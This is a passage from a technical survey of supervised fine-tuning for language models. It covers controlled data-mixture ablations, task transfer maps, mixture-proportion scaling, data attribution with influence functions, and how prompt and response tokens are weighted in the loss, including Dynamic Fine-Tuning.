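| Allow many attempts per problem | The lead vanishes, so the gain was mostly in reliability | The lead persists or grows |
| Have several judges compare responses of similar length without markdown, in both orders | The preference disappears | The preference remains, and human raters share it |

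## Testing the supervised data mixture

Once a developer has good evidence that a capability really changed, the SFT data are a natural place to look for the cause. But adding one dataset to a mixture changes several things at once.

### What changes when a dataset is added

If a developer adds 20,000 mathematics problems to a mixture of 100,000 examples to test the effect of the new content, the old data's share of the mixture also falls from 100% to 83%. Training also takes longer. With one epoch and batches of 100 examples, it takes 1,200 steps instead of 1,000. Because the learning rate usually declines over a run, a longer run also changes the learning rate at which the model trains on the old examples.

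The total is the sum of its parts, so a single pair of runs can't separate these effects. Four runs do better:

| Run | Old examples | New examples | Filler examples | Old data's share | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mixture | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Addition | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 83% | 1,200 |
| Replacement | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 80% | 1,000 |
| Filler control | 100,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 83% | 1,200 |

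The addition run differs from the run on the old mixture in both content and training length, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. The replacement run keeps the number of steps fixed but removes 20,000 old examples. If the model's coding score falls, the cause may be the smaller amount of code in its training data rather than the added mathematics.

The filler control isolates the effect of the new data's content because it differs from the addition run only in what the other 20,000 examples contain. The old examples, mixture shares and number of training steps are the same. The result is always relative to the filler, so fresh examples from the old sources are a good choice for a developer who wants to know whether the new data are better than more of the same. Since mathematics responses tend to be long, the filler should also match the new data in the number of tokens that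 enter the loss.

### Tülu 3's leave-one-out runs

Many developers test a mixture by removing one dataset at a time. A well-known example from 2024 is Tülu 3, a family of open instruction-tuned models. For *Tulu 3* (2024), its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the full SFT mixture and on four versions that each lacked one kind of data:

| SFT mixture | Average of 12 scores | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
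|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without mathematics | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |

WildChat consists of real conversations between users and chatbots. The persona data are synthetic examples that target mathematics, coding and precise instruction following. Removing each dataset mostly damaged the skill it was meant to teach. The exception was GSM8K, which the paper lists among the scores that fell without the persona data, although its table shows a rise of 0.6 points.

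The drops in the average are unlikely to be seed noise. Five runs of the full 8B recipe had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. The developers chose the best of these as their final model, so each drop is overstated by about 0.2 points. At 70B, three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a drop of one or two points in a single run could be seed noise.

Removing a dataset also makes the mixture smaller, sometimes much smaller. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) reports that mathematics makes up around half of Tülu 3's SFT tokens. The run without mathematics therefore probably had much less training, yet its scores in coding, reading and general reasoning changed by a point or less. The mathematics data may have little effect on these skills, or the shorter training may have done some harm that the larger share of the remaining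 data offset. A run that replaced the mathematics with an equal amount of filler could distinguish these explanations.

### One task can help another that harms it

Fixing the number of training examples removes the difference in size. Siboni and Rostami (2026) did this across 751 fine-tuning runs in *A Helps B While B Hurts A* to measure how each type of training task affects the others. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 88 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence. The test questions came from 22 newer papers.

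Every run used exactly 6,000 examples, divided equally among between one and seven task types. To measure the effect on a target task, Siboni and Rostami left that task out of training. They then fitted the target's accuracy $y_T$ after training on a set of task types $M$ with

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_S b_{S \to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon,$$

where $z_S$ is 1 if task type $S$ is in the mixture and 0 otherwise. From each coefficient they subtracted the average for that target. The result is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when $S$ takes the place of an average task type. Together these numbers form what they call a transfer map.

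Training Qwen3-32B on definitions raised its accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but training it on multi-hop questions lowered its accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Training on causal explanations improved critiques by 3.1 points, while training on critiques worsened causal explanations by 2.4. The largest negative effect was a 9.7-point drop on multi-hop questions after training on critiques. The effects in the two directions differed reliably in 14 of the 28 task pairs, and in three of those, one task clearly helped the other but was clearly harmed by it. A developer who chooses training data by its similarity to the target task would miss these differences, because similarity is the same in both directions.

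We have to subtract the average because we can't estimate a separate benefit of variety from the data. The number of task types in a mixture, $d$, always equals the sum of the $z_S$. If we add a term $g\,d$ to the formula, raising $g$ by 1 and lowering every coefficient by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. "More tasks help" and "the average task helps" are therefore the same claim in such an experiment, and it doesn't justify including every task. On Qwen3-32B, which task types were in a mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy, while the number of task types explained 11%.

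### Predictions recorded before training

To test the map, Siboni and Rostami used it to choose a mixture for each target, keeping only task types whose coefficient was positive before the subtraction. Before training, they recorded how much better they predicted each chosen mixture would do than an equal mixture of all seven available task types. They then trained both mixtures with three seeds each. Besides Qwen3-32B, they tested a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and a second corpus of abstracts on cancer immunotherapy.

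| Model and corpus | Target | Predicted gain | Measured gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Critiques | 3.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Multi-hop questions | 9.9 | 11.9 | 7.0 to 16.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Causal explanations | 2.6 | −0.9 | −4.7 to 2.9 |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | Critiques | 5.0 | 8.6 | 6.7 to 10.5 |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | Multi-hop questions | 14.9 | 13.8 | 3.8 to 23.7 |
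| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | Causal explanations | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, immunotherapy | Multi-hop questions | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 to 5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, immunotherapy | Causal explanations | 1.2 | −1.0 | −9.8 to 7.9 |

The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. Six of the eight gains are clearly above zero. For critiques, the map's predictions were in the right direction but too small, falling below the measured intervals. The two misses, both on causal explanations, may be partly due to the scoring rule, which counts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer exceeds 0.85. Without this threshold, all eight effects are positive, so the answers did become more similar to the references, but too few passed the threshold.

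Most of the predicted gain on critiques and multi-hop questions came from dropping one harmful task type. On Qwen3-32B, the chosen mixture reached 34% on multi-hop questions, compared with 22% for the equal mixture. This specialisation lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 2.4 points.

The map also transferred to smaller Qwen3 models, where the mixtures chosen with Qwen3-32B beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 tests. Seven of these gains were clearly above zero. The map transferred poorly to the immunotherapy abstracts, but that corpus also had fewer training examples and about a tenth as many test questions, so the cause is uncertain.

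The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of a dataset's share of the mixture from the effect of its number of examples. Dropping four of seven task types leaves each of the rest with 2,000 examples instead of 857, so some of the benefit may come from the additional examples rather than from removing the harmful ones. The starting models had also already been instruction-tuned, and a base model might respond differently. The map also ignores training order, which can matter. Siboni and Rostami predicted that training on the more helpful of two task types last would raise accuracy by an amount calculated from the map. This held for one of five pairs, while another showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

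### Choosing proportions from small runs

The transfer map helps a developer decide which data to include. Li and colleagues address how much of each to use. Their method predicts the validation loss in each domain, such as mathematics or code, from the number of training tokens:

$$L_i \approx C_i\,\big(N_i + k_i\,(N - N_i)^{a_i}\big)^{-\gamma_i} + E_i.$$

$N_i$ is the number of tokens from domain $i$, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. The term $k_i (N - N_i)^{a_i}$ converts tokens from all other domains into an equivalent number of tokens from domain $i$. The exponent $\gamma_i$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the amount of data grows, and $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove.

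To fit the five constants, Li and colleagues first fine-tune the chosen model on a small sample with equal amounts of every domain. They then change one domain at a time to a third, a half, twice or three times its original amount. For three domains this takes 13 small runs. Once the constants are fitted, an optimiser searches for the proportions that minimise the sum of the predicted losses at the full budget.

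They compared the resulting proportions with a grid of 21 mixtures of instruction following, mathematics and code, using four models and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The method's perplexity was on average 0.66% higher than the best mixture's in the grid. The best proportions varied with the budget, so the best mixture in a small trial may not be the best for the full run.

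The method explains transfer between domains less convincingly than it chooses proportions. In the runs used to fit a domain's constants, the amount of other data never changes, so the transfer term is a fixed number. Many combinations of $k_i$ and $a_i$ give the same number and fit equally well, but they make different predictions for a larger budget. The formula also pools all the other domains, so it can't represent a mixture in which one helps and another harms.

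A lower loss also does not guarantee better benchmark scores. When Li and colleagues reweighted the Tülu 3 data for Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity on held-out examples of precise instruction following fell from 2.17 to 2.06, but the IFEval score dropped from 65.3 to 51.2. They suggest that the model overfitted, because their method had to repeat the limited data in this domain many times. The average of six benchmarks still rose from 61.1 to 63.8, but only because the score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 68.3. The average of the other five fell by about 1.5 points. Validation loss had no visible relation to benchmark scores on Orca, a second collection of SFT data. A developer who uses the method should therefore choose validation data that closely resemble the intended use.

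### Groups of data that favour different skills

The examples within each dataset matter, as well as the proportions between datasets. In *DynamixSFT*, Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025) divided each dataset in the Tülu 2 mixture into thirds by how well a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could predict the responses. They merged the matching thirds into three groups, which had the same sources but differed in the larger model's loss, and trained Llama 3.2 1B on each.

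| Training data | Knowledge and reasoning | Coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| High-loss third | 29.6 | 20.0 |
| Medium-loss third | 29.1 | 19.9 |
| Low-loss third | 28.5 | 22.3 |

The high-loss examples gave the best results in knowledge and reasoning, and the low-loss ones in coding and mathematics. The differences are small, and over half of the gap in coding and mathematics comes from one benchmark, GSM8K. Loss may also be a proxy for other properties of the examples, such as length.

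*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), which used Qwen3-8B as the base model, ranked examples by how little the instruction helps predict the response. Examples where the instruction gave weak guidance helped mathematics, while those where the instruction and response were closely tied helped coding. In the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, the same third of the data was best for both skills. The two studies used different measures and models, so their results don't contradict each other outright, but neither supports a general rule about "hard" or "easy" examples.

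Shin and colleagues change the mixture during training. At regular intervals, their method, DynamixSFT, takes a trial step on each dataset and measures how much the loss on that dataset falls. It then samples more from the datasets with the largest improvements, while staying near the original proportions. Compared with sampling in proportion to dataset size, this raised Llama 3.2 1B's average over ten benchmarks by 1.0 point with the Tülu 2 data and 1.7 points with the Tülu 3 data.

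The gains reported for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to interpret. The scores for proportional sampling match those published in *Tulu 3* to the decimal on all ten benchmarks. Shin and colleagues probably reused the published results instead of retraining. If so, other differences in training or evaluation may contribute to the gain. Adaptive sampling also complicates later ablations, because the mixture depends on the model and the seed. Anyone who changes the loss has to record the data actually used or replay the same sequence of examples in both runs.

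### The same SFT data on different base models

An SFT mixture's effect depends on what the base model learned in pretraining. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They then fine-tuned every model on the same SFT data and tested each one on 20 benchmarks before and after.

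If SFT preserved the order of the models, their scores before and after would be strongly correlated across the nine mixtures. The average correlation was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. Correlations were higher for science and common-sense questions, and below 0.3 at both sizes on two tests of language understanding, WiC and MultiRC. For the smaller models, the correlation was negative on two benchmarks, at about −0.3. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine mixtures. A correlation of 0.6 on a single benchmark has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9.

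Model size could also reverse the effect of pretraining data. FineWeb-Edu is a web dataset filtered for educational content. Compared with the general web dataset RefinedWeb, it raised accuracy on natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another) by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points at 1 billion. The reversal was smaller after SFT but still present. The educational data helped on science questions at both sizes.

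Fan and colleagues used a single SFT mixture, so their experiment shows that models respond differently to the same data, but not whether the best mixture depends on the base model. Testing that requires fine-tuning several base models on each of several SFT datasets. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) did this on a large scale and found that, on a map of the tuned models, they clustered mainly by model family and much less by training data. Increasing the SFT data from 1,000 to 20,000 examples moved the models only slightly on this map.

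In the Tülu 3 experiments, removing all the mathematics data lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MATH benchmark by 8 points. Training Qwen 2.5 7B instead of Llama on the full mixture raised the score by 17.9 points, and using a version of Qwen with extra mathematics in pretraining raised it by another 7.0.

### LIMA and the number of examples

In 2023, it seemed that very little SFT data might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens. On 300 prompts, human raters judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

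Based on this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. But the comparison with Alpaca doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because the two datasets also differed in their prompts and in the source of their responses. Smaller experiments with a 7B model were better controlled. With 2,000 examples in both sets, filtering forum answers for quality and style raised a ChatGPT judge's rating by 0.5 on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, but adding examples without more variety helped little.

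Those tests mostly measured whether people or an AI judge liked the responses, which depends heavily on style. Later work has found less support for the hypothesis on tests that require a specific skill. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 1,000 examples of the target task gave much better results on mathematics and multi-hop questions than 1,000 LIMA examples, so the difference came from the content of the examples rather than their number. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that the 2024 study also found that improvements in style levelled off after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data.

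More data can greatly improve performance on long tasks. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model to fix software problems over many steps. As the SFT data grew from nothing to 60,000 examples, the share of problems the model solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%, and the gains began to level off only after 48,000 examples. Training on the full Tülu 3 mixture also gave better average results than training on smaller samples of it, although the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell as the data increased.

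Other recent evidence supports a version of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how short a program can be and still adapt a base model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly 545 bytes, brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas none of the unadapted models scored above 29.6%. Such a program is far too short to contain much mathematics, so the base model must already have had most of the skill. SFT on a handful of examples might not bring it out equally well. On IFEval, the best scores required programs more than two thousand times as long.

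Whether a small SFT dataset is enough also depends on later training stages. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* found that a little SFT data could teach OLMo 2 1B the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. Without reinforcement learning, the SFT data would have to teach both form and reasoning.

Comparing datasets by size alone also ignores which model wrote the responses. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses from different models and found that the choice of response model had strong and unpredictable effects, and that no model's responses were best on every benchmark. A test of dataset size should therefore draw random samples from one pool, so that the smaller sets have the same mix of sources and response models as the larger ones.

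### Tracing a capability to single examples

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how it would differ if it were retrained without a given example. Developers can use them to estimate which examples in a dataset mattered, whereas testing this directly would take a separate retraining run for each example.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the total loss, where the gradient is zero. Give one training example $d$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves by some $\Delta\theta$ to a point where the gradients balance again. To a first approximation,

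$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(d) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(d).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around the minimum. The loss on a test question $q$ changes by $\nabla L(q)^{\top}\Delta\theta$, which equals $-\epsilon$ times the influence score

$$\tau(d, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(d).$$

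A positive score means giving the example more weight should lower the loss on the question. For a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 10 give a score of 0.6. If the gradients had opposite signs, the score would be −0.6, and the example would be harmful.

Real models have too many weights for an exact calculation. The Hessian of a 4-billion-parameter model has 16 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it, usually layer by layer. Fine-tuning also generally stops before reaching a minimum, and removing a whole dataset is not a small change. Researchers therefore need to check influence scores against retrained models.

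One common check is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers remove random subsets of the training data and add up the influence scores of the removed examples to predict how much the test loss will change. They then retrain without each subset and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A correlation of 1 means the predicted ranking was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than chance. Another check removes the highest-scoring examples and measures how much the retrained model's accuracy falls.

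### Where data attribution fails

These methods can become much less accurate when many documents contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. When a fact appeared in one document, the attribution method TRAK recovered about 90% of the correct documents. With 50 documents per fact, this fell below 10%. EK-FAC, which uses a different approximation of the Hessian, dropped from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the format of the test questions reduced TRAK's recovery rate to nearly zero. Keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names were distinctive.

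Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging over tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the rest add noise. The ordinary training loss makes this worse because its gradient for a token contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Once the model predicts a token of the fact with 99% probability, this factor is 0.01 and the token contributes little to the gradient. When the simplest method used a loss without this factor and only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, it recovered all of the correct documents in one difficult setting, up from 1%.

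Changing the loss also helped in a retraining test on a separate benchmark. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and 40% with the new one. Retraining without the documents is better evidence of cause than finding documents that state a fact, because if 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing.

Even scores that pass a retraining test may apply to only one run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on equal parts of web text and artificial arithmetic. This is pretraining rather than instruction tuning, but it allowed them to repeat training often. They used MAGIC, which calculates influence by working backwards through every training step. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores were unusable. Limiting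 the size of the numbers made the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, which could be chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

Lee and colleagues then compared rankings of the same blocks of training data across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The correlation was never above 0.09. A block that helped in one run was about as likely to harm as to help in another, presumably because its effect depends on the model's weights when training reaches it. An explanation such as "this example taught the model to multiply" may therefore not hold for another model trained on identical data.

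Patterns by type of data were much more stable. In every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among the highest-impact blocks. In one set of scores, both were over twice as common as expected among the 5% most helpful blocks and among the 5% most harmful. Being common among the most helpful blocks therefore doesn't show that a dataset helps overall.

Deleting a whole type of data is a more direct test. Lee and colleagues did this with three seeds for each type, and compared the results with runs where they removed the same number of blocks at random. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. Without arithmetic facts it solved 126, and without step-by-step programs it solved 139. The worked examples may have helped partly because they had the same layout as the test problems.

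## Testing the supervised loss: which tokens count and how much

How much each token counts in the loss also affects what a model learns from a dataset. The usual SFT loss leaves out prompt tokens, a practice known as prompt masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rationale that the model has to write responses, not users' questions, and that training on prompts might make it memorise them. Researchers have tested whether masking is the best choice, and some newer losses also weight response tokens unequally.

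### Separate weights for prompt and response

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, propose a general loss called Weighted Instruction Tuning. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_P$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_R$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_{j=1}^{P} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda_r \sum_{t=1}^{R} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

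$N$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. With several examples, the sums and $N$ cover all of them. Weights of $(\lambda_p, \lambda_r) = (0, 1)$ give the usual masked loss, and $(1, 1)$ gives the pretraining loss.

Suppose the prompt is a 300-token passage with a question, and the answer has 30 tokens.

| Prompt weight | Response weight | N | Weight of each answer token | Answer's share of the total weight |
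|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1/30 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 330 | 1/330 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 330 | 1/330 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 330 | 1/330 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 1/60 | 100% |

The answer's share falls gradually as the prompt weight rises. But the weight of each answer token falls to one eleventh of its value as soon as the prompt weight is above zero, because $N$ jumps from 30 to 330.

The losses in the first and last rows differ only by a factor of two. *InfoSFT* (2026) notes that the learning rate can absorb a constant factor like this. With AdamW, the usual optimiser, the factor has even less effect, because AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If two such runs give different scores, the cause is the effective learning rate or chance.

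### Two studies from 2024

Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for the prompt weight, with a default of 0.01. The documentation suggested that it could stabilise training on short responses. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested this claim in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B with ten prompt weights between 0 and 1 on three versions of the Alpaca dataset, using one seed.

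The prompt weight had no significant relationship with the scores on the two versions with long responses. On the third, where responses were about 8% as long as prompts, the scores followed a quadratic curve that peaked at a weight of 0.24. More stable training didn't explain this, since the training loss fluctuated more with small non-zero weights than with a weight of zero.

The peak of 0.24 is a compromise between two patterns. Four tests with multiple-choice questions or short answers did best with weights between 0.01 and 0.1, but the scores varied by less than 2 points. On two tests where an AI judge rates longer responses, scores rose by about 20 points as the weight approached 1. How Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the short-response dataset may explain this rise. They took examples with long responses, moved the response into the prompt, and asked the model to guess the original question.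 Counting the prompt tokens therefore trained the model to write the original long responses, which counting the tokens of ordinary user prompts would not do.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared the masked loss with one that counts both prompt and response, leaving out only template markers. These are their results for Llama 2 7B on seven datasets:

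| Dataset | Examples | Prompt length ÷ response length | Change in average of 18 tests | Change in AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 26.3 | +0.7 | +5.4 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.9 | +0.5 | +5.0 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 3.3 | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 0.6 | +2.4 | +1.7 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 0.6 | +2.2 | +3.2 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 0.3 | +2.5 | +9.2 |
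| LIMA | 1,030 | 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that training on prompts helps most when prompts are long compared with responses, or when there are few examples. The table only partly supports this. The largest gain in win rate came from a dataset with short prompts, and LIMA, the smallest dataset, had no gain. A separate experiment gives better evidence on size. It used samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from the Tülu 2 data, all with prompts about ten times as long as responses, and the gain grew as the number of examples fell.

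Training on both prompts and responses improved scores on the 18 tests mostly by reducing the damage from fine-tuning. The base model averaged 49.3, and six of the seven models trained this way still scored lower. Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting. On LIMA, including the prompt in the loss raised the average training loss on responses from 1.37 to 1.45 but lowered the loss on other data from 1.32 to 1.17.

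### The 525 runs of Weighted Instruction Tuning

Chatterjee and colleagues varied both weights in steps of 0.2, which gives 35 combinations. They trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of three datasets: LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2. For each of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, they compared the best weights with the usual loss, using the average score on five benchmarks.

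The usual loss was never the best. The best combination had an average relative gain of 6.55% over it, and the median gain was 1.2 points. The four gains above 5 points came from Llama 3 8B on all three datasets and Mistral 7B on Alpaca.

These gains are probably too high, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best weights using the same benchmark scores they report. Even if all 35 combinations were equally good, the usual loss would have a 65% chance of never coming first in the 15 comparisons. For Mistral 7B on Tülu 2, the best combination had a prompt weight of zero, so it differed from the usual loss only by a constant factor. It still scored 1.0 point higher, which suggests that differences of this size can come from chance or the effective learning rate.

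The results also give some support to masking. The best prompt weight was zero in more than 40% of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Only 5 of the 35 weight combinations have a prompt weight of zero, so choosing at random would give zero about 14% of the time.

Chatterjee and colleagues then applied DPO to all 525 models, which gives a more realistic estimate of the benefit. The average gain over the usual loss was 8.0% when they chose the weights by the scores after DPO, but only 2.4% when they kept the weights that had been best before DPO.

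The evidence for lowering the response weight is strongest on IFEval, where weights below 0.4 were best in 9 of 15 cases, about twice as many as random choice would give. Training with loss only on the Tülu 2 prompts also improved the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval.

### Where the studies agree

All three studies found cases where including prompt tokens in the loss helped, but none found a prompt weight that was best in every case. The two 2024 studies suggest that the prompt loss limits overfitting, which is a greater risk when there are few response tokens.

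The studies seem to disagree about the effect of response length. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the best prompt weight rises as responses get longer relative to prompts, whereas the 2024 studies found more benefit with short responses. But the newer correlation is based on only three datasets, and its value of 0.5 is the lowest positive rank correlation possible with three untied points.

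On cleaned Alpaca data, Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant effect, but Chatterjee and colleagues found gains of up to 10.8 points. Chatterjee and colleagues also varied the response weight and reported the best of 35 runs. None of the studies tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, so some of the differences may arise because the learning rate suited one loss better.

The 2024 results are mainly of historical interest for developers training on today's long reasoning responses, which leave less room for this kind of overfitting. In data with tool use, such as Rufus-Air's, masking tool output also avoids training the model to predict what its tools return.

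### Averaging and summing token losses

Say a batch contains one response of 30 tokens and one of 1,000. There are three common ways to combine their losses:

- **Average over all tokens:** The long response gets 97% of the weight.
- **Average within each response, then across responses:** Each response gets half the weight, so a token in the short one counts 33 times as much as a token in the long one.
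- **Sum:** The proportions are the same as in the average over all tokens, but batches with more tokens produce larger gradients.

The influence of long responses can change even when nobody edits the loss function. If a GPU fits only one response at a time, some training code averages the loss within each response and then averages the results. On a larger GPU that processes many responses together, the same code averages over all their tokens, so long responses have more influence.

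*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) defines the standard SFT loss as an average over response tokens, whereas Shi and colleagues write theirs as a sum. They processed one example per GPU and accumulated gradients up to a batch of 128, so how much each token counted in their runs depends on how the code scaled each example.

The aggregation method can also distort a test of prompt masking. Suppose one example has a 300-token prompt and a 30-token answer, and another has these lengths reversed. If the code averages the loss within each example, masking the prompts gives both answers a total weight of 1. Including the prompts reduces the short answer's weight to 0.09 but the long answer's only to 0.91, so the long answer now has ten times the weight of the short one. To avoid this, researchers can divide the summed loss by the number of response tokens in the whole batch, both with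 and without masking, which keeps every answer token's weight fixed.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Recent alternatives change the weights of individual response tokens. The best known is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for reproducing the training response $y^*$ exactly and 0 otherwise. The SFT gradient is then

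$$-\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is the gradient used in reinforcement learning, except for the division by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which becomes very large for unlikely responses. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes SFT overfit to text the model finds improbable. To cancel the factor, DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability $p_t$:

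$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t) \log p_t.$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats $p_t$ as a constant when computing the gradient. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, this loss has the same gradient as $-\sum_t p_t$. DFT therefore increases the expected number of tokens the model predicts correctly, but it can neglect a few very unlikely tokens.

The table shows how strongly each loss raises the score (logit) of the correct token. It includes a simpler alternative that keeps the usual loss but drops tokens with a probability below 0.2.

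| Probability of the correct token | Usual loss: $1-p$ | DFT: $p(1-p)$ | Usual loss without unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics examples. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with the usual loss and to 31.6 with DFT. Weighting each response by its total probability, instead of weighting tokens individually, left the average at 15.8. DFT did worse on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, lowering accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while the usual loss raised it to 36.6%. DFT gives very little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so the model can hardly learn new facts from them.

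### Independent tests of DFT

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested the equivalent loss $-p$ in three domains. Before training, models assigned the training responses an average probability of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 for puzzles with large letters drawn in text characters.

| Domain and model | Usual loss | $-p$ loss | Usual loss without tokens below 0.2 |
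|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 | not tested |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 45.9 | not tested |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 | not tested |

This confirms that more than one team has found the gains in mathematics. It also suggests that the gains come mostly from ignoring unlikely tokens, since dropping those tokens worked about as well. In general instruction tuning, the usual loss won more comparisons than $-p$ for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but $-p$ won more for a 14-billion-parameter one.

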